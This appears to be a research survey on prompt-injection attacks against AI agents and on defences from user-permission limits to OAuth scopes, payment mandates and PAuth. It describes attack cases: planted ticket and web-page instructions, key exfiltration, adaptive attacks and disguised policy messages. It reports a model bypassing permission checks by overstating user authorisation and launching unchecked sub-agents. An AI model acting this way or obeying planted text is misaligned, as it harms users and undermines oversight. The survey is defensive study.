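The Opus 4.8 figures come from VentureBeat, the Fable 5 figure from Digital Applied (2026), the Opus 5 figures from The Decoder, and the GPT-5.6 figures from TechRepublic. OpenAI's two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol against indirect attacks, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

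The rates aren't directly comparable. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing what fails, is a harder test than a fixed set of messages. The setting also matters. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 7.03% in coding, but VentureBeat reports that it had a rate of 31% as a browser agent before safeguards engaged. OpenAI's low rate is for direct attacks, which come from the user. An agent that reads email also faces indirect attacks, for which OpenAI's rate is about 75 times higher.

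The lowest rates aren't due to training alone, because Anthropic also uses classifiers to screen for attacks. In the coding test, safeguards of this kind cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by about 70%.

Fable 5.1's safeguards also sometimes send a request to an older fallback model. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 card's tests ran on the fallback. An attack success rate measured only on the newest model could therefore understate the risk to its users.

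The browser result for Opus 5 is the best evidence for this view, but zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about 5% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

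Google has disclosed less. By March 2026, according to VentureBeat, it had published only relative improvements for Gemini 3, with no attack success rate to compare. All the figures in the table also predate Anthropic's November release, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) introduces as the world's most powerful model.

### Cheaper models

Many companies run agents on cheaper models than the flagships. Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 audit paper, which presented ScopeGate, also reports a comparison of 27 models. Each model read text that asked for an unauthorised action and presented it as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials, and the 15 flagship models did so in 18.9%.

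None of these attempts breached a real system, because the tools were simulated. A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the model issued the forbidden call or revealed a planted marker. A real service might have refused the call.

The paper gives no paired confidence interval for the gap between the two groups, so the precision of that estimate is unclear. Results also varied widely within each group. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview never attempted the action and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted it in 98% of trials, but both groups contained models with unusually high rates. For a company choosing a model, that model's own result is therefore a better guide than its price. Mellafe Zuvic sorted the models by cost and suitability for heavy traffic, and doesn't claim to know which ones companies use.

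A separate set of tests showed how much the wording matters. Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude request for a dangerous action with one that presented the same action as part of the task:

| Model | Crude request | Presented as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |

The confidence intervals for these three differences are all well above zero. But one researcher wrote all the attacks, and each took place in a single exchange. A test that used only the crude wording would have made Gemma look immune.

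### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested whether 12 published defences could withstand an attacker who had studied them. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful material out of a model. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences.

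The automated attacks all worked as a loop. A program proposed some attacks, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the promising ones to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote successful messages. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model on the scores. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

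Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo had a published success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, the trained defence meant for agents. The adaptive search raised that rate to 96%. Against StruQ, the attack succeeded in every case the researchers tried.

Defences that didn't change the model also did badly. Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses, marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts. The success rate of attacks against it rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. Three of four classifiers that screened for attacks let more than 90% through, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

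On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the humans because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, but a real agent also faces more than one attacker.

Many of the successful messages looked like ordinary office procedure. One told the agent that a new company policy required it to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file, and nothing in it looked like an attempt to override the user. Others imitated the system's own instructions. An employee who received such a message could call a colleague to check, but a model often has only the text. Anthropic's September card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Better results on a prompt injection benchmark therefore don't guarantee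 better judgement about authority in general.

The study is limited as evidence about agents in use today. The researchers gave attackers large amounts of computing power and, for some defences, feedback such as a classifier's confidence score. An outsider attacking a commercial service would usually have less of both. The researchers also tested the defences on models that newer ones have since surpassed. Their aim was to show that the usual tests are misleading, and they caution against using the attack success rates to compare defences.

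Better training could still help. In earlier work on image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, but generating new attacks against the model during training gave real robustness to that kind of attack. OpenAI's self-play is closer to the second method. But if OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks, the 0.05% rate mainly shows resistance to an attacker used in its training.

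Later results weaken the study's most pessimistic reading. In Anthropic's coding tests, which used an adaptive attacker, the attack success rate fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5 within a few weeks. Developers have also accepted the case for human testing. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, along with government institutes in Britain and the United States, worked with Gray Swan on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026).

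### A thousand hostile messages

Suppose an agent meets 1,000 hostile messages and each has a 1% chance of success. On average, ten will succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

To bring that chance down to 1%, the success rate per message would have to be about one in 100,000. Maya may never receive 1,000 hostile invitations, but a customer service agent that answers the public could receive that many hostile messages quickly.

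Independence is a doubtful assumption, and Anthropic's own data show why. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts with strong attacks:

| Attempts | Measured | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Repeated attempts succeeded less often than independence predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Let $P$ be the chance of success in a particular scenario, which varies from one scenario to the next. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is then

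$$1 - E[(1-P)^n] \leq 1 - (1-E[P])^n$$

The right-hand side is the figure for independent attempts with the same average success rate. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in 1% of scenarios and never work in the rest. An attacker who tried 1,000 times in one randomly chosen scenario would have only a 1% chance of breaking in, but one who tried 1,000 different scenarios would succeed in about ten.

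Other kinds of dependence between attempts increase the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt. Once a message works, the attacker can send it to other people whose agents use the same model, and many of those agents may fail together. An average success rate of 1% could therefore describe months without a successful attack, followed by many in one day.

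In its late 2025 browser test, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment. The published rate of 1% is the percentage of attacks that succeeded out of those each model encountered. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could have been much higher.

### Low rates combined with limits

Supporters of training can reply that developers can combine a well-trained model with rules outside it. Suppose those rules block 19 of every 20 harmful calls the model attempts. A model that obeys 1% of 1,000 hostile messages would then cause about 0.5 harmful actions on average. A model that obeys 60%, the average for the cheaper models in Mellafe Zuvic's comparison, would cause about 30. ScopeGate would stop either model from paying an unlisted account, but the better model is more likely to refuse when an attacker asks for something the rules allow.

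This reply is sound, but the arithmetic is probably optimistic because attackers who know the rules will concentrate on what they permit, so the rules will block fewer of the attempts that get past the model. The security company PromptArmor tested Claude in a sandbox that restricted which internet addresses it could reach. VentureBeat reports that planted instructions made Claude send private data out through Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list. The attack worked against both the small Haiku model and Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

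A person watching the agent may also miss such an attack. After reviewing Anthropic's Cowork product, Willison objected that it is unfair to expect ordinary users to watch for suspicious actions.

A model can get around the limits placed on it even without an attacker. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model started sub-agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. A company that combines training with limits therefore has to put the checks where neither the agent nor any sub-agents it starts can turn them off.

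## Whether limiting an agent to its user's permissions solves the problem

Software outside the model can enforce a rule that an agent may never do more than the person it serves is allowed to do. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* tells customers who build agents that when a person starts a request, that person's permissions must limit what the agent does. The rule is attractive because companies already record what each employee may open, and because nobody has to predict how the model will behave or write a policy for every tool.

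How well the rule works depends on whom the agent is serving when an attack happens. This is easy to determine when an employee asks the agent for something off limits, but much harder when the agent is working for one person and reading text written by another.

### The rule in formal terms

Siu and colleagues state the problem in terms of a permission graph $R$, in which a pair $(a, b)$ means that $a$ may access $b$. Their condition for a confused deputy restates the first two of Gallo's. In the employee's salary query, the target is the personnel database:

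$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

In their view, the agent's mistake is using its own permissions instead of the employee's. The proposed rule requires both pairs to be in $R$ before the agent acts, so the query fails.

The check has to cover the particular resource. Siu and colleagues class the salary query as a failure of source authorization, the requirement that instructions come from an authorized source. But any instruction from a logged-in user, including this employee, meets the source condition in their combined formula. The query fails a separate condition, which requires permission for each flow of information between a source and a destination. A company that checked only who gave the instructions would therefore still reveal the salaries.

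The check also has to use the company's own access records. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a malicious document and stores a note that a user, Alice, has temporary administrator rights over all databases. If the agent later consults its notes to decide what Alice may see, it will apply the rule correctly and still give her access to every database.

Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the agent may do only what both it and its user are allowed to do:

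$$P_{effective} = P_{user} \cap P_{agent}$$

In Red Hat's demonstration, Bob works in finance and administration and can open three of five documents: a financial report, the administrative policies and a summary open to everyone. He uses a summarising agent cleared for finance and engineering. He can open only the financial report and the public summary through the agent. It can't show him the engineering roadmap because he isn't allowed to see it, or the administrative policies because the agent isn't cleared for them. Even an agent cleared for every department couldn't show Bob the personnel guidelines, because he isn't allowed to see those either.

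### The rule applied to the attacks

ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage support tickets, runs its agents with the permissions of whoever starts the interaction, unless a customer configures them differently. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested this setup by creating a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket and wrote in its description that any agent reading it should copy the contents of another ticket into this one.

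An administrator then used an agent to categorise the planted ticket. That agent called a second agent that could edit records, and the private contents appeared in a ticket that the low-privileged user could read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role.

ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and it clarified its documentation (The Hacker News, 2025). AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, but its test is still a clear counterexample to the idea that limiting an agent to its user's permissions solves the problem. The administrator was allowed to read and edit both tickets, so checking the agent's actions against the administrator's permissions would not have revealed the attack.

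The table applies the rule to this test and to the five main cases described earlier. Each has two results, because the "requester" could be either the agent's user or the person who wrote the text that steered the agent.

| Attack | Whose access the agent used | Stopped by the user's permissions? | Stopped by the text author's permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's support assistant | Meta's | Yes | Yes |
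| GitHub demonstration | The repository owner's | No | Yes |
| EchoLeak | The employee's | No | Yes |
| Cline's issue-sorting agent | The project's | Depends on who the user is | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud's replies | The developer's | No | Yes |
| ServiceNow test | The administrator's | No | Yes |

In the Meta case, the attackers used the assistant themselves and wrote the messages, so both readings give the same answer. In the GitHub, EchoLeak, Alibaba Cloud and ServiceNow cases, the person using the agent was entitled to the information, and someone else wrote the instructions. Cline is ambiguous because the person who opened an issue set the agent running, but the agent was working for the project's maintainers, who could run code there. Cline's answer in the last column also assumes that the attacker began with an issue title, which nobody has confirmed.

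### The logged-in user or the author of the text

Siu and colleagues take the requester to be the authenticated user who started the task. This is practical because a company can look up an employee's permissions, whereas a web page has no account. Because they classify prompt injection separately, limiting the agent to the user's permissions does solve the confused deputy problem as they define it.

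*Delegation Without Trust* applies the name to the cases they exclude, and Gallo's definition allows either reading. People who disagree about whether user permissions are enough may therefore agree on all the facts of an attack and disagree only about who the requester is.

Surapani and colleagues avoid having to choose by keeping two records, one of who holds authority and who passed it on, and another of where content came from and where it may go. An email inbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can write to it. The software should consult both records whenever the agent calls a tool, whereas comparing the agent's permissions with its user's draws only on the first.

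Sometimes the outsider asks the agent openly. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers had people who did not own the agents ask them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private email. The agents complied with most of the requests, refusing only those that looked overtly suspicious, and disclosed 124 email records. Limiting each agent to its user's permissions would have protected the email only if the "user" was the person talking to the agent rather than its owner.

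An agent that stays within its user's permissions can still reveal information to other people who see its answers. Suppose a finance director asks an agent about salaries in a chat channel she shares with her whole department. She is allowed to see the figures, but her colleagues can read the reply too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends that an agent's permissions be consistent with those of the people who will receive its output, which here would mean everyone in the channel.

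### *Silent Egress*

The best measurements for the second reading come from *Silent Egress*, by four researchers at eBay. They treat web content as the less privileged party and the agent as the deputy it misuses. Their test agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and could make web requests. A secret key was in its context. In each run:

1. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page.
2. The software fetched the page automatically and put its title, description and text into the model's context.
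3. An instruction planted in the page told the agent to "verify connectivity" by sending the key to an outside address.
4. A server controlled by the researchers recorded any request that arrived.

The researchers planted the instruction in four places: the title, the description, the body and the text of a link. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and told the agent to send the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, and the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user gave no sign of the leak. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

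Limiting this agent to its user's permissions would have prevented none of the 423 leaks, because the user owned the key and could have sent a request to any website. The page's author had no right to the key, so under the second reading, every leak was a misuse of authority.

Splitting the key made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when told to send the key whole and in 185 of 240 when told to split it. The share of runs in which the first request exposed sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. The paper gives a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests, which can't be right because those three include the first. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain.

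The researchers also tested several defences, running each 30 times. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages reduced the leak rate from 100% to 66.7%. Marking the page as untrusted made no difference. A list of four approved domains, enforced outside the model, blocked every leak. The user could visit other sites, so this limit was stricter than the user's own permissions.

The 88.1% figure shouldn't be applied to commercial agents. The researchers call it a lower bound because their planted instructions were simple. But they also made the attack easier by putting the key directly in the context and giving the model very little guidance. They tested one small model, and the newer models described in the previous section resist such instructions much better. The finding about permissions is more general, because it depends on what the user was allowed to do, not on how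 often the model followed the planted instructions.

### Text that informs a decision without authorising it

Treating the text's author as the requester would stop every attack in the table. Applied strictly, however, this approach becomes the privilege-drop rule that the NCSC endorses, which blocks much of an agent's legitimate work.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) proposes avoiding this by letting information influence an agent's decision without granting any authority. If someone asks an agent to send a report to a colleague, a retrieved document may supply facts for the report and a trusted directory may supply the colleague's address, but neither can approve sending the report to anyone else. The permission still comes from the user, and each source may affect only certain parts of the action.

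Under this approach, an action must fall within the user's permissions, but that alone is not enough to allow it. The agent could use the ServiceNow ticket to choose a category, but the ticket could not authorise it to open a second ticket. To enforce this, the software needs information about what each source is for, which the company's existing access records don't contain. Limiting the agent to its user's permissions was appealing largely because it required only those records.

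### Agents with no user present

Many agents start work without anyone asking. AWS distinguishes agents that act for a user from those triggered by a schedule, an event, an alarm or another agent. An agent that runs scheduled checks on a company's servers, for example, has no user whose permissions could limit it.

Red Hat's demonstration refuses any request that has no user behind it, which is safe but rules out the overnight check. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* instead gives an agent running without a user its own identity, with only the permissions its job requires. This makes it a service-credential agent. Comparing it with a user no longer offers any protection, so its safety depends on how narrowly someone has set the agent's permissions.

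A company could also treat the employee who set up the agent as its permanent user. The rule would then limit the agent to that employee's permissions, but the employee may have far more access than the agent's task requires, and may change jobs or leave. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes existing methods as inadequate for agents that keep working without the user.

An agent can also talk with someone who holds no permissions yet, as Meta's support assistant did with locked-out users. Gallo's broader idea of what a principal is entitled to cause fits this case better. An account's owner is entitled to cause a password reset, as long as the link goes to the address on file. The address comparison that Meta promised would enforce that limit without restricting the assistant to the requester's permissions.

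### The cost of giving an agent everything its user can do

The easiest way to keep an agent within its user's permissions is to give it the user's own token. This guarantees that the agent can't exceed those permissions, but it also grants the agent all of them, even those a task doesn't require. Costello's administrator needed an agent to choose a category for a ticket, which didn't require the right to edit other records or assign roles.

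Replacing a service credential with a user's can therefore make an attack worse. For example, an agent might look up delivery dates through an account that can read only one table. If its developers switch it to run with the permissions of whichever employee is asking, a junior clerk can no longer use it to see restricted orders. But when the head of finance uses it, an outsider who has hidden instructions in a delivery note may be able to reach the payroll.

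Giving an agent the user's token also makes it harder to tell from the record which of them took an action. AWS lists a similar practice among common mistakes and recommends that the agent keep its own identity and use a token that also names the user.

AWS advises limiting an agent to its user's permissions, but also says the agent must not inherit them. The two are compatible if the user's permissions are an upper limit and the agent's own permissions are set separately within that limit, as in Red Hat's version. How well this works depends on the agent's own permissions, because an agent cleared for everything would still have all of its user's access under Red Hat's formula.

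Invariant Labs advised GitHub users to give an agent access only to the repositories it needs. Narrower permissions reduce what an attacker can reach, but they can't exclude anything the task requires, such as private code the owner wants help with.

*After the identity fix*, an SC Media commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, gives an example of the remaining gap. A user asks an agent to summarize a PDF, and hidden text in the file leads the agent to change a customer's email address and reset the password. Every credential is valid and narrowly scoped, and the records correctly show who delegated what to whom, but nobody asked for either change.

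### Evidence that would settle how much the rule achieves

Public accounts of attacks rarely contain the facts needed to test the rule. Meta's letter identifies the check that failed but not the credential that the software used to reset passwords. The filing with the Maine Attorney General gives the number of people affected and nothing about permissions. A useful incident record would state:

- which account or token the agent used for the harmful action;
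- who was using the agent at the time, if anyone;
- who wrote the text that led to the action;
- whether each of those people could have taken the action directly.

If the user could not have taken the action, limiting the agent to its user's permissions would have stopped it. If the user could have taken it but the text's author could not, that limit would have failed, and checking the source of the text might have worked. Separate agent identities would help with the first two entries. The third requires a record of what the model read, which a company may be reluctant to keep if it includes private email.

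Controlled tests could answer the question sooner. Researchers could run the same tasks and attacks on an agent with a broad service account, then with the user's permissions, and then with only the permissions that the user and agent share. They would need to count both the attacks that succeeded and the legitimate tasks that failed. Siu and colleagues point out that current benchmarks don't specify who is authenticated or which information flows are allowed, so their results can't be sorted this way.

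Zhou and Zhang also want evaluators to count the unauthorised effects that remain possible, whether or not the model attempts them. If evaluators counted only attempts, a well-trained model might have ignored Costello's ticket and earned a perfect score, even though another attacker with a more effective message could still have used the administrator's full permissions.

Limiting an agent to its user's permissions clearly stops only one of the six attacks in the table, but that attack, the one on Meta, may have affected as many as 20,225 people. The four attacks that the rule clearly fails to stop have no confirmed victims. Neither the number of attacks stopped nor the number of people affected is a fair estimate of the rule's value, because researchers choose which demonstrations to publish and a single breach accounts for nearly all of the known harm to users' accounts.

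## Whether an OAuth grant can record what the user wanted

Limiting an agent to its user's permissions does not stop a harmful action that the user was allowed to take but never asked for. To catch such an action, a service would need a record of what the user asked the agent to do. For most agents, the closest record is the OAuth grant, the list of scopes the user approved on a consent screen, perhaps months earlier.

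Suppose Maya also has an agent that handles her email:

1. In March, she connects the agent to her mailbox. The consent screen lists permission to read mail and to send it. She approves both because she wants the agent to answer routine messages.
2. In June, she asks it to summarise the month's invoices.
3. The agent reads the invoices. One message, apparently from a supplier, contains hidden text telling any assistant to forward them all to an outside address.
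4. The model follows the instruction and produces a tool call to send the email. The surrounding software attaches Maya's token.
5. The mail service confirms that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers sending. It sends the email.

The grant specifies whose mailbox the agent may use, what kinds of action it may take and for how long, but it contains nothing about invoices or a summary. Inckot, in *Who's Driving?*, gives a similar example and observes that even a properly scoped token doesn't record why the user granted it. Inckot works for Runlayer, which is building a gateway between agents and MCP servers.

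### What a consent screen takes for granted

A consent screen gives people real control under four conditions:

- The developer has fixed what the application does.
- The user knows, when giving consent, what the application will do.
- The available scopes match the task.
- Whoever presents the token intends the request.

Developers largely decide in advance how ordinary applications will behave. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) studied 62 applications that connect to Google accounts. Seven needed data only during set-up, 36 when the user did something, and 19 on a schedule. An agent's needs are harder to predict because the model chooses each action as it works. Surapani and colleagues point out that planning steps, retrieved documents and the output of other tools may come between the user's request and the action.

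Users often can't tell what they are agreeing to, even with ordinary applications. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) collected data on more than 8,000 third-party applications for Microsoft 365 and could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Of the three ways they compared to install the Wikipedia app, only one gave the user any information about the app's permissions. Better disclosure would help, but nobody could have told Maya in March what her agent would do in June.

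A service also treats any request with a valid token as one the user wants. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, note that the service can't distinguish the action the user wanted from any other that the scope permits. Audience binding wouldn't have helped Maya, because the right application presented her token to the right service.

### Scopes broader than the task

Many services offer only a few broad scopes. For example, a travel application that looks for itineraries in flight confirmations must request access to all of a user's Gmail messages, because Google offers no narrower scope that would work. Li and colleagues judged that 50 of their 62 applications (81%) requested more data than they needed. The researchers inferred each application's needs from its description, so the figure is approximate.

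MCP can add to the excess, because a client that gets no guidance from a server requests every scope the server lists. According to the November 2025 specification, general-purpose clients usually know too little about a service to choose among its scopes, so the rule leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user. The July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), keeps the rule. Maya may therefore have to decide which permissions an agent needs for tasks she hasn't thought of yet.

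In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured excess permissions in the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. Their system, also called MiniScope, starts from a service's documentation, which lists the methods (individual operations) that each scope permits. It treats one scope as broader than another if the first permits all of the second's methods and more. A solver then looks for the set of scopes that covers every planned call with the lowest total weight, where scopes that permit more methods weigh more.

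The table shows how many methods each connector's requested scopes permitted, and how many the solver's choice would permit.

| Service | ChatGPT, requested | ChatGPT, solver's choice | Claude, requested | Claude, solver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

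Six of the nine connectors requested more permissions than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested permission to change and delete emails and events, although ChatGPT advertised only the ability to read them. These figures date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since. Add-ons written by other developers have the same problem. One type is a skill, a package of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent a particular job. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and found 6,590 with excessive privileges.

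In Zhu and colleagues' tests, asking a language model to choose the scopes worked less well than using the solver. Commercial models matched the solver's choice for 70–83% of requests, and open models matched it for 20–34%.

Sometimes there is no single smallest grant to find. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the scopes that authorise each operation. Let $M(s)$ be the set of operations that scope $s$ permits. A grant $F$, which is a set of scopes, then permits

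$$A(F) = \bigcup_{s \in F} M(s)$$

A grant $F$ is sufficient for a task $T$ if $T \subseteq A(F)$, and it is smaller than another grant $G$ if $A(F)$ is a proper subset of $A(G)$. Two sufficient grants may each permit something the other doesn't, in which case neither is smaller.

Reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, is one such task. One scope permits 286 methods, some of which change data. Another permits 565 methods across more services, all read-only. A company worried about damage would prefer the second scope, while one worried about leaks might prefer the first. A solver that counts methods, as MiniScope does, would choose the first because it permits fewer methods, even though some of them change data.

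Xu found no single smallest grant for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and 3.2% of Google tasks. Each task was a group of related operations from the companies' tables, so the percentages don't measure how often working agents face the problem. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

Even the narrowest OAuth scope usually authorises a type of action, such as "transfer", rather than a specific action, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". Sharma and colleagues call the first an operator and the second an operation. A bank could add a scope for transfers up to $500, but it would need a huge number of scopes to cover every combination of amount and recipient. It also couldn't write a scope in advance for "a quarter of my balance", because the amount depends on what another service reports during the task.

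### Requests that name an amount and a recipient

Rich authorization requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023, let an application describe in detail what it is requesting permission to do. The extension adds a structured list to the authorization request. Each entry has a type, and the service defines the other fields that type needs.

Suppose Maya asks her agent to pay a £420 invoice from a printing company. The application sends her bank a request of type "payment" with the amount, the company's name and its account number. The bank's authorization server shows Maya these details. If she agrees, it issues a token tied to them, and the bank's payment service should reject that token for any other payment.

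The application writes the request, and an agent's application may take the values in it from the model. If a false invoice has misled the model, the request will contain the attacker's account number, and the token will authorise the payment the attacker wanted. Maya reads the details on her bank's page, which the agent can't alter, so she has a chance to notice a wrong amount. She is less likely to notice a wrong account number for a company she pays once a year.

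The invoice summary is easier to protect. If the mail service supported such requests, the application could ask only to read messages from certain suppliers, and the token would give the agent no way to send anything. But the application would have to write the request before the agent read any mail, or the hidden text could influence the request. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses this order for coding agents. Before the model sees any project files or tool output, the software predicts the permissions a task will need, then enforces that prediction as an upper limit. Instructions hidden in a file therefore can't raise the limit. However, the limit also can't include anything the agent learns by reading, such as the account number on an invoice.

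Services have to do much of the work needed for an OAuth grant to record what the user wanted. Li and colleagues point out that a service would have to change its interfaces, keep the old ones working for existing applications and allow a long time for the transition. Sharma and colleagues add that each call would need its own details, so a user would have to approve every step of a long task.

### Consent added during the task

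Step-up authorization, in which an agent asks for more permissions during a task, records only the additional scopes. When an MCP server refuses a call, it lists the scopes the call needs.

A misled model can't change the server's list, but it can trigger the permission request by attempting what the attacker wants. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it after replying. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail, including deletion. The user wanted only a reply, so this request is a useful warning.

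Maya would get no such warning about the forwarded invoices, because in March she approved sending. MiniScope has the same limit. According to its designers, it doesn't stop an attack within a scope the user has already granted, such as one that uses the same tool with different values.

### Transaction tokens

A payment request may pass through several of a bank's internal services, such as one that checks for fraud and another that moves the money. If each service receives only the user's original access token, an intruder in one service could use that token to make a different request to the next.

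Transaction tokens, which an IETF working group has developed, address this problem. When a request arrives from outside, the bank's token service issues a short-lived, signed token for use within the bank. The token can record the user, the service that asked for it, and details such as the amount and the recipient. Later services check the signature, so none of them can alter these details unnoticed.

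The token service, not the model, writes the record. But the service bases it on the incoming request, where a misled model may already have put the attacker's account number. The signature would then protect that number from changes all the way to the payment. A transaction token shows that the bank carried out the request it received, but not that Maya wanted it.

### Signed payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give merchants and banks evidence that a customer authorised an agent's purchase. The evidence takes the form of mandates, which are cryptographically signed statements. The first version has one kind of mandate for customers who are present at the purchase and another for those who are not:

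- A cart mandate records the exact items, the price and the merchant. The merchant writes and signs it, and the customer then approves it with a key on their own device.
- An intent mandate lets the agent buy something later, while the customer is away. It describes in ordinary language what the customer wants and can include limits, such as a list of merchants and an expiry date. The agent writes the description, and the customer confirms and signs it.

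A misled model could put the wrong goods in a cart or choose a dishonest shop, but it doesn't have the customer's key, so it can't approve the purchase. The customer also sees the cart the merchant signed, not the agent's description of it.

An intent mandate leaves more room for error. The model might describe the purchase too broadly, and the customer might not notice. Even a good description can't rule out every bad purchase. If a customer asks for running shoes under £100, text on a hostile shop's page could lead the agent to buy poor ones for £99, and the mandate would cover the purchase.

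Neither kind of mandate would have protected Maya's invoices, because forwarding an email isn't a purchase.

### Treating the request as the permission

Sharma and colleagues propose a more general approach called PAuth, in which the user's request itself authorises the steps needed to carry it out. They give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account:

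1. The user submits the request through a trusted interface, which sends it to both banks.
2. Each bank uses a language model to translate the request into the call it expects. Chase expects a transfer to Citi for the user's Citi balance divided by four.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed "envelope" that records where the figure came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100 and supplies the envelope.
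5. Chase checks the signature and the arithmetic, then makes the payment.

If the agent asked for $101 or named another recipient, Chase would ask the user to approve the change. A conventional spending limit of $500 would allow either change. The agent doesn't write any part of the record, so a hidden instruction that misleads the agent can't change what Chase expects. In Maya's case, the mail service would expect calls to read invoices but none to send mail.

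PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 improper calls in tests that its researchers built, largely by adapting AgentDojo. They assumed that every request was unambiguous and that the user reviewed it carefully. Every service would also have to see the user's request and translate it correctly with a language model. The researchers expect most translation errors to cause an unnecessary prompt rather than let an attack through, because a service refuses anything it doesn't expect.

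An envelope shows where a value came from but doesn't establish that the value is accurate, so PAuth could still approve the payment if Maya had asked her agent to pay a false invoice.

### How well people check what they approve

Most of these methods rely on a person to refuse when something looks wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

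Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A controlled experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

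The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have paid less attention. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Even if ordinary users refused three times as often, they would approve more than half of such commands.

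Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either switched to a mode that skips permission checks or turned off prompts for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

People seem to look more closely at plans. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes the whole task, so users can compare it with what they asked for. But they may also reject a plan because they dislike its technical approach, so the figure doesn't show how many harmful plans they would catch.

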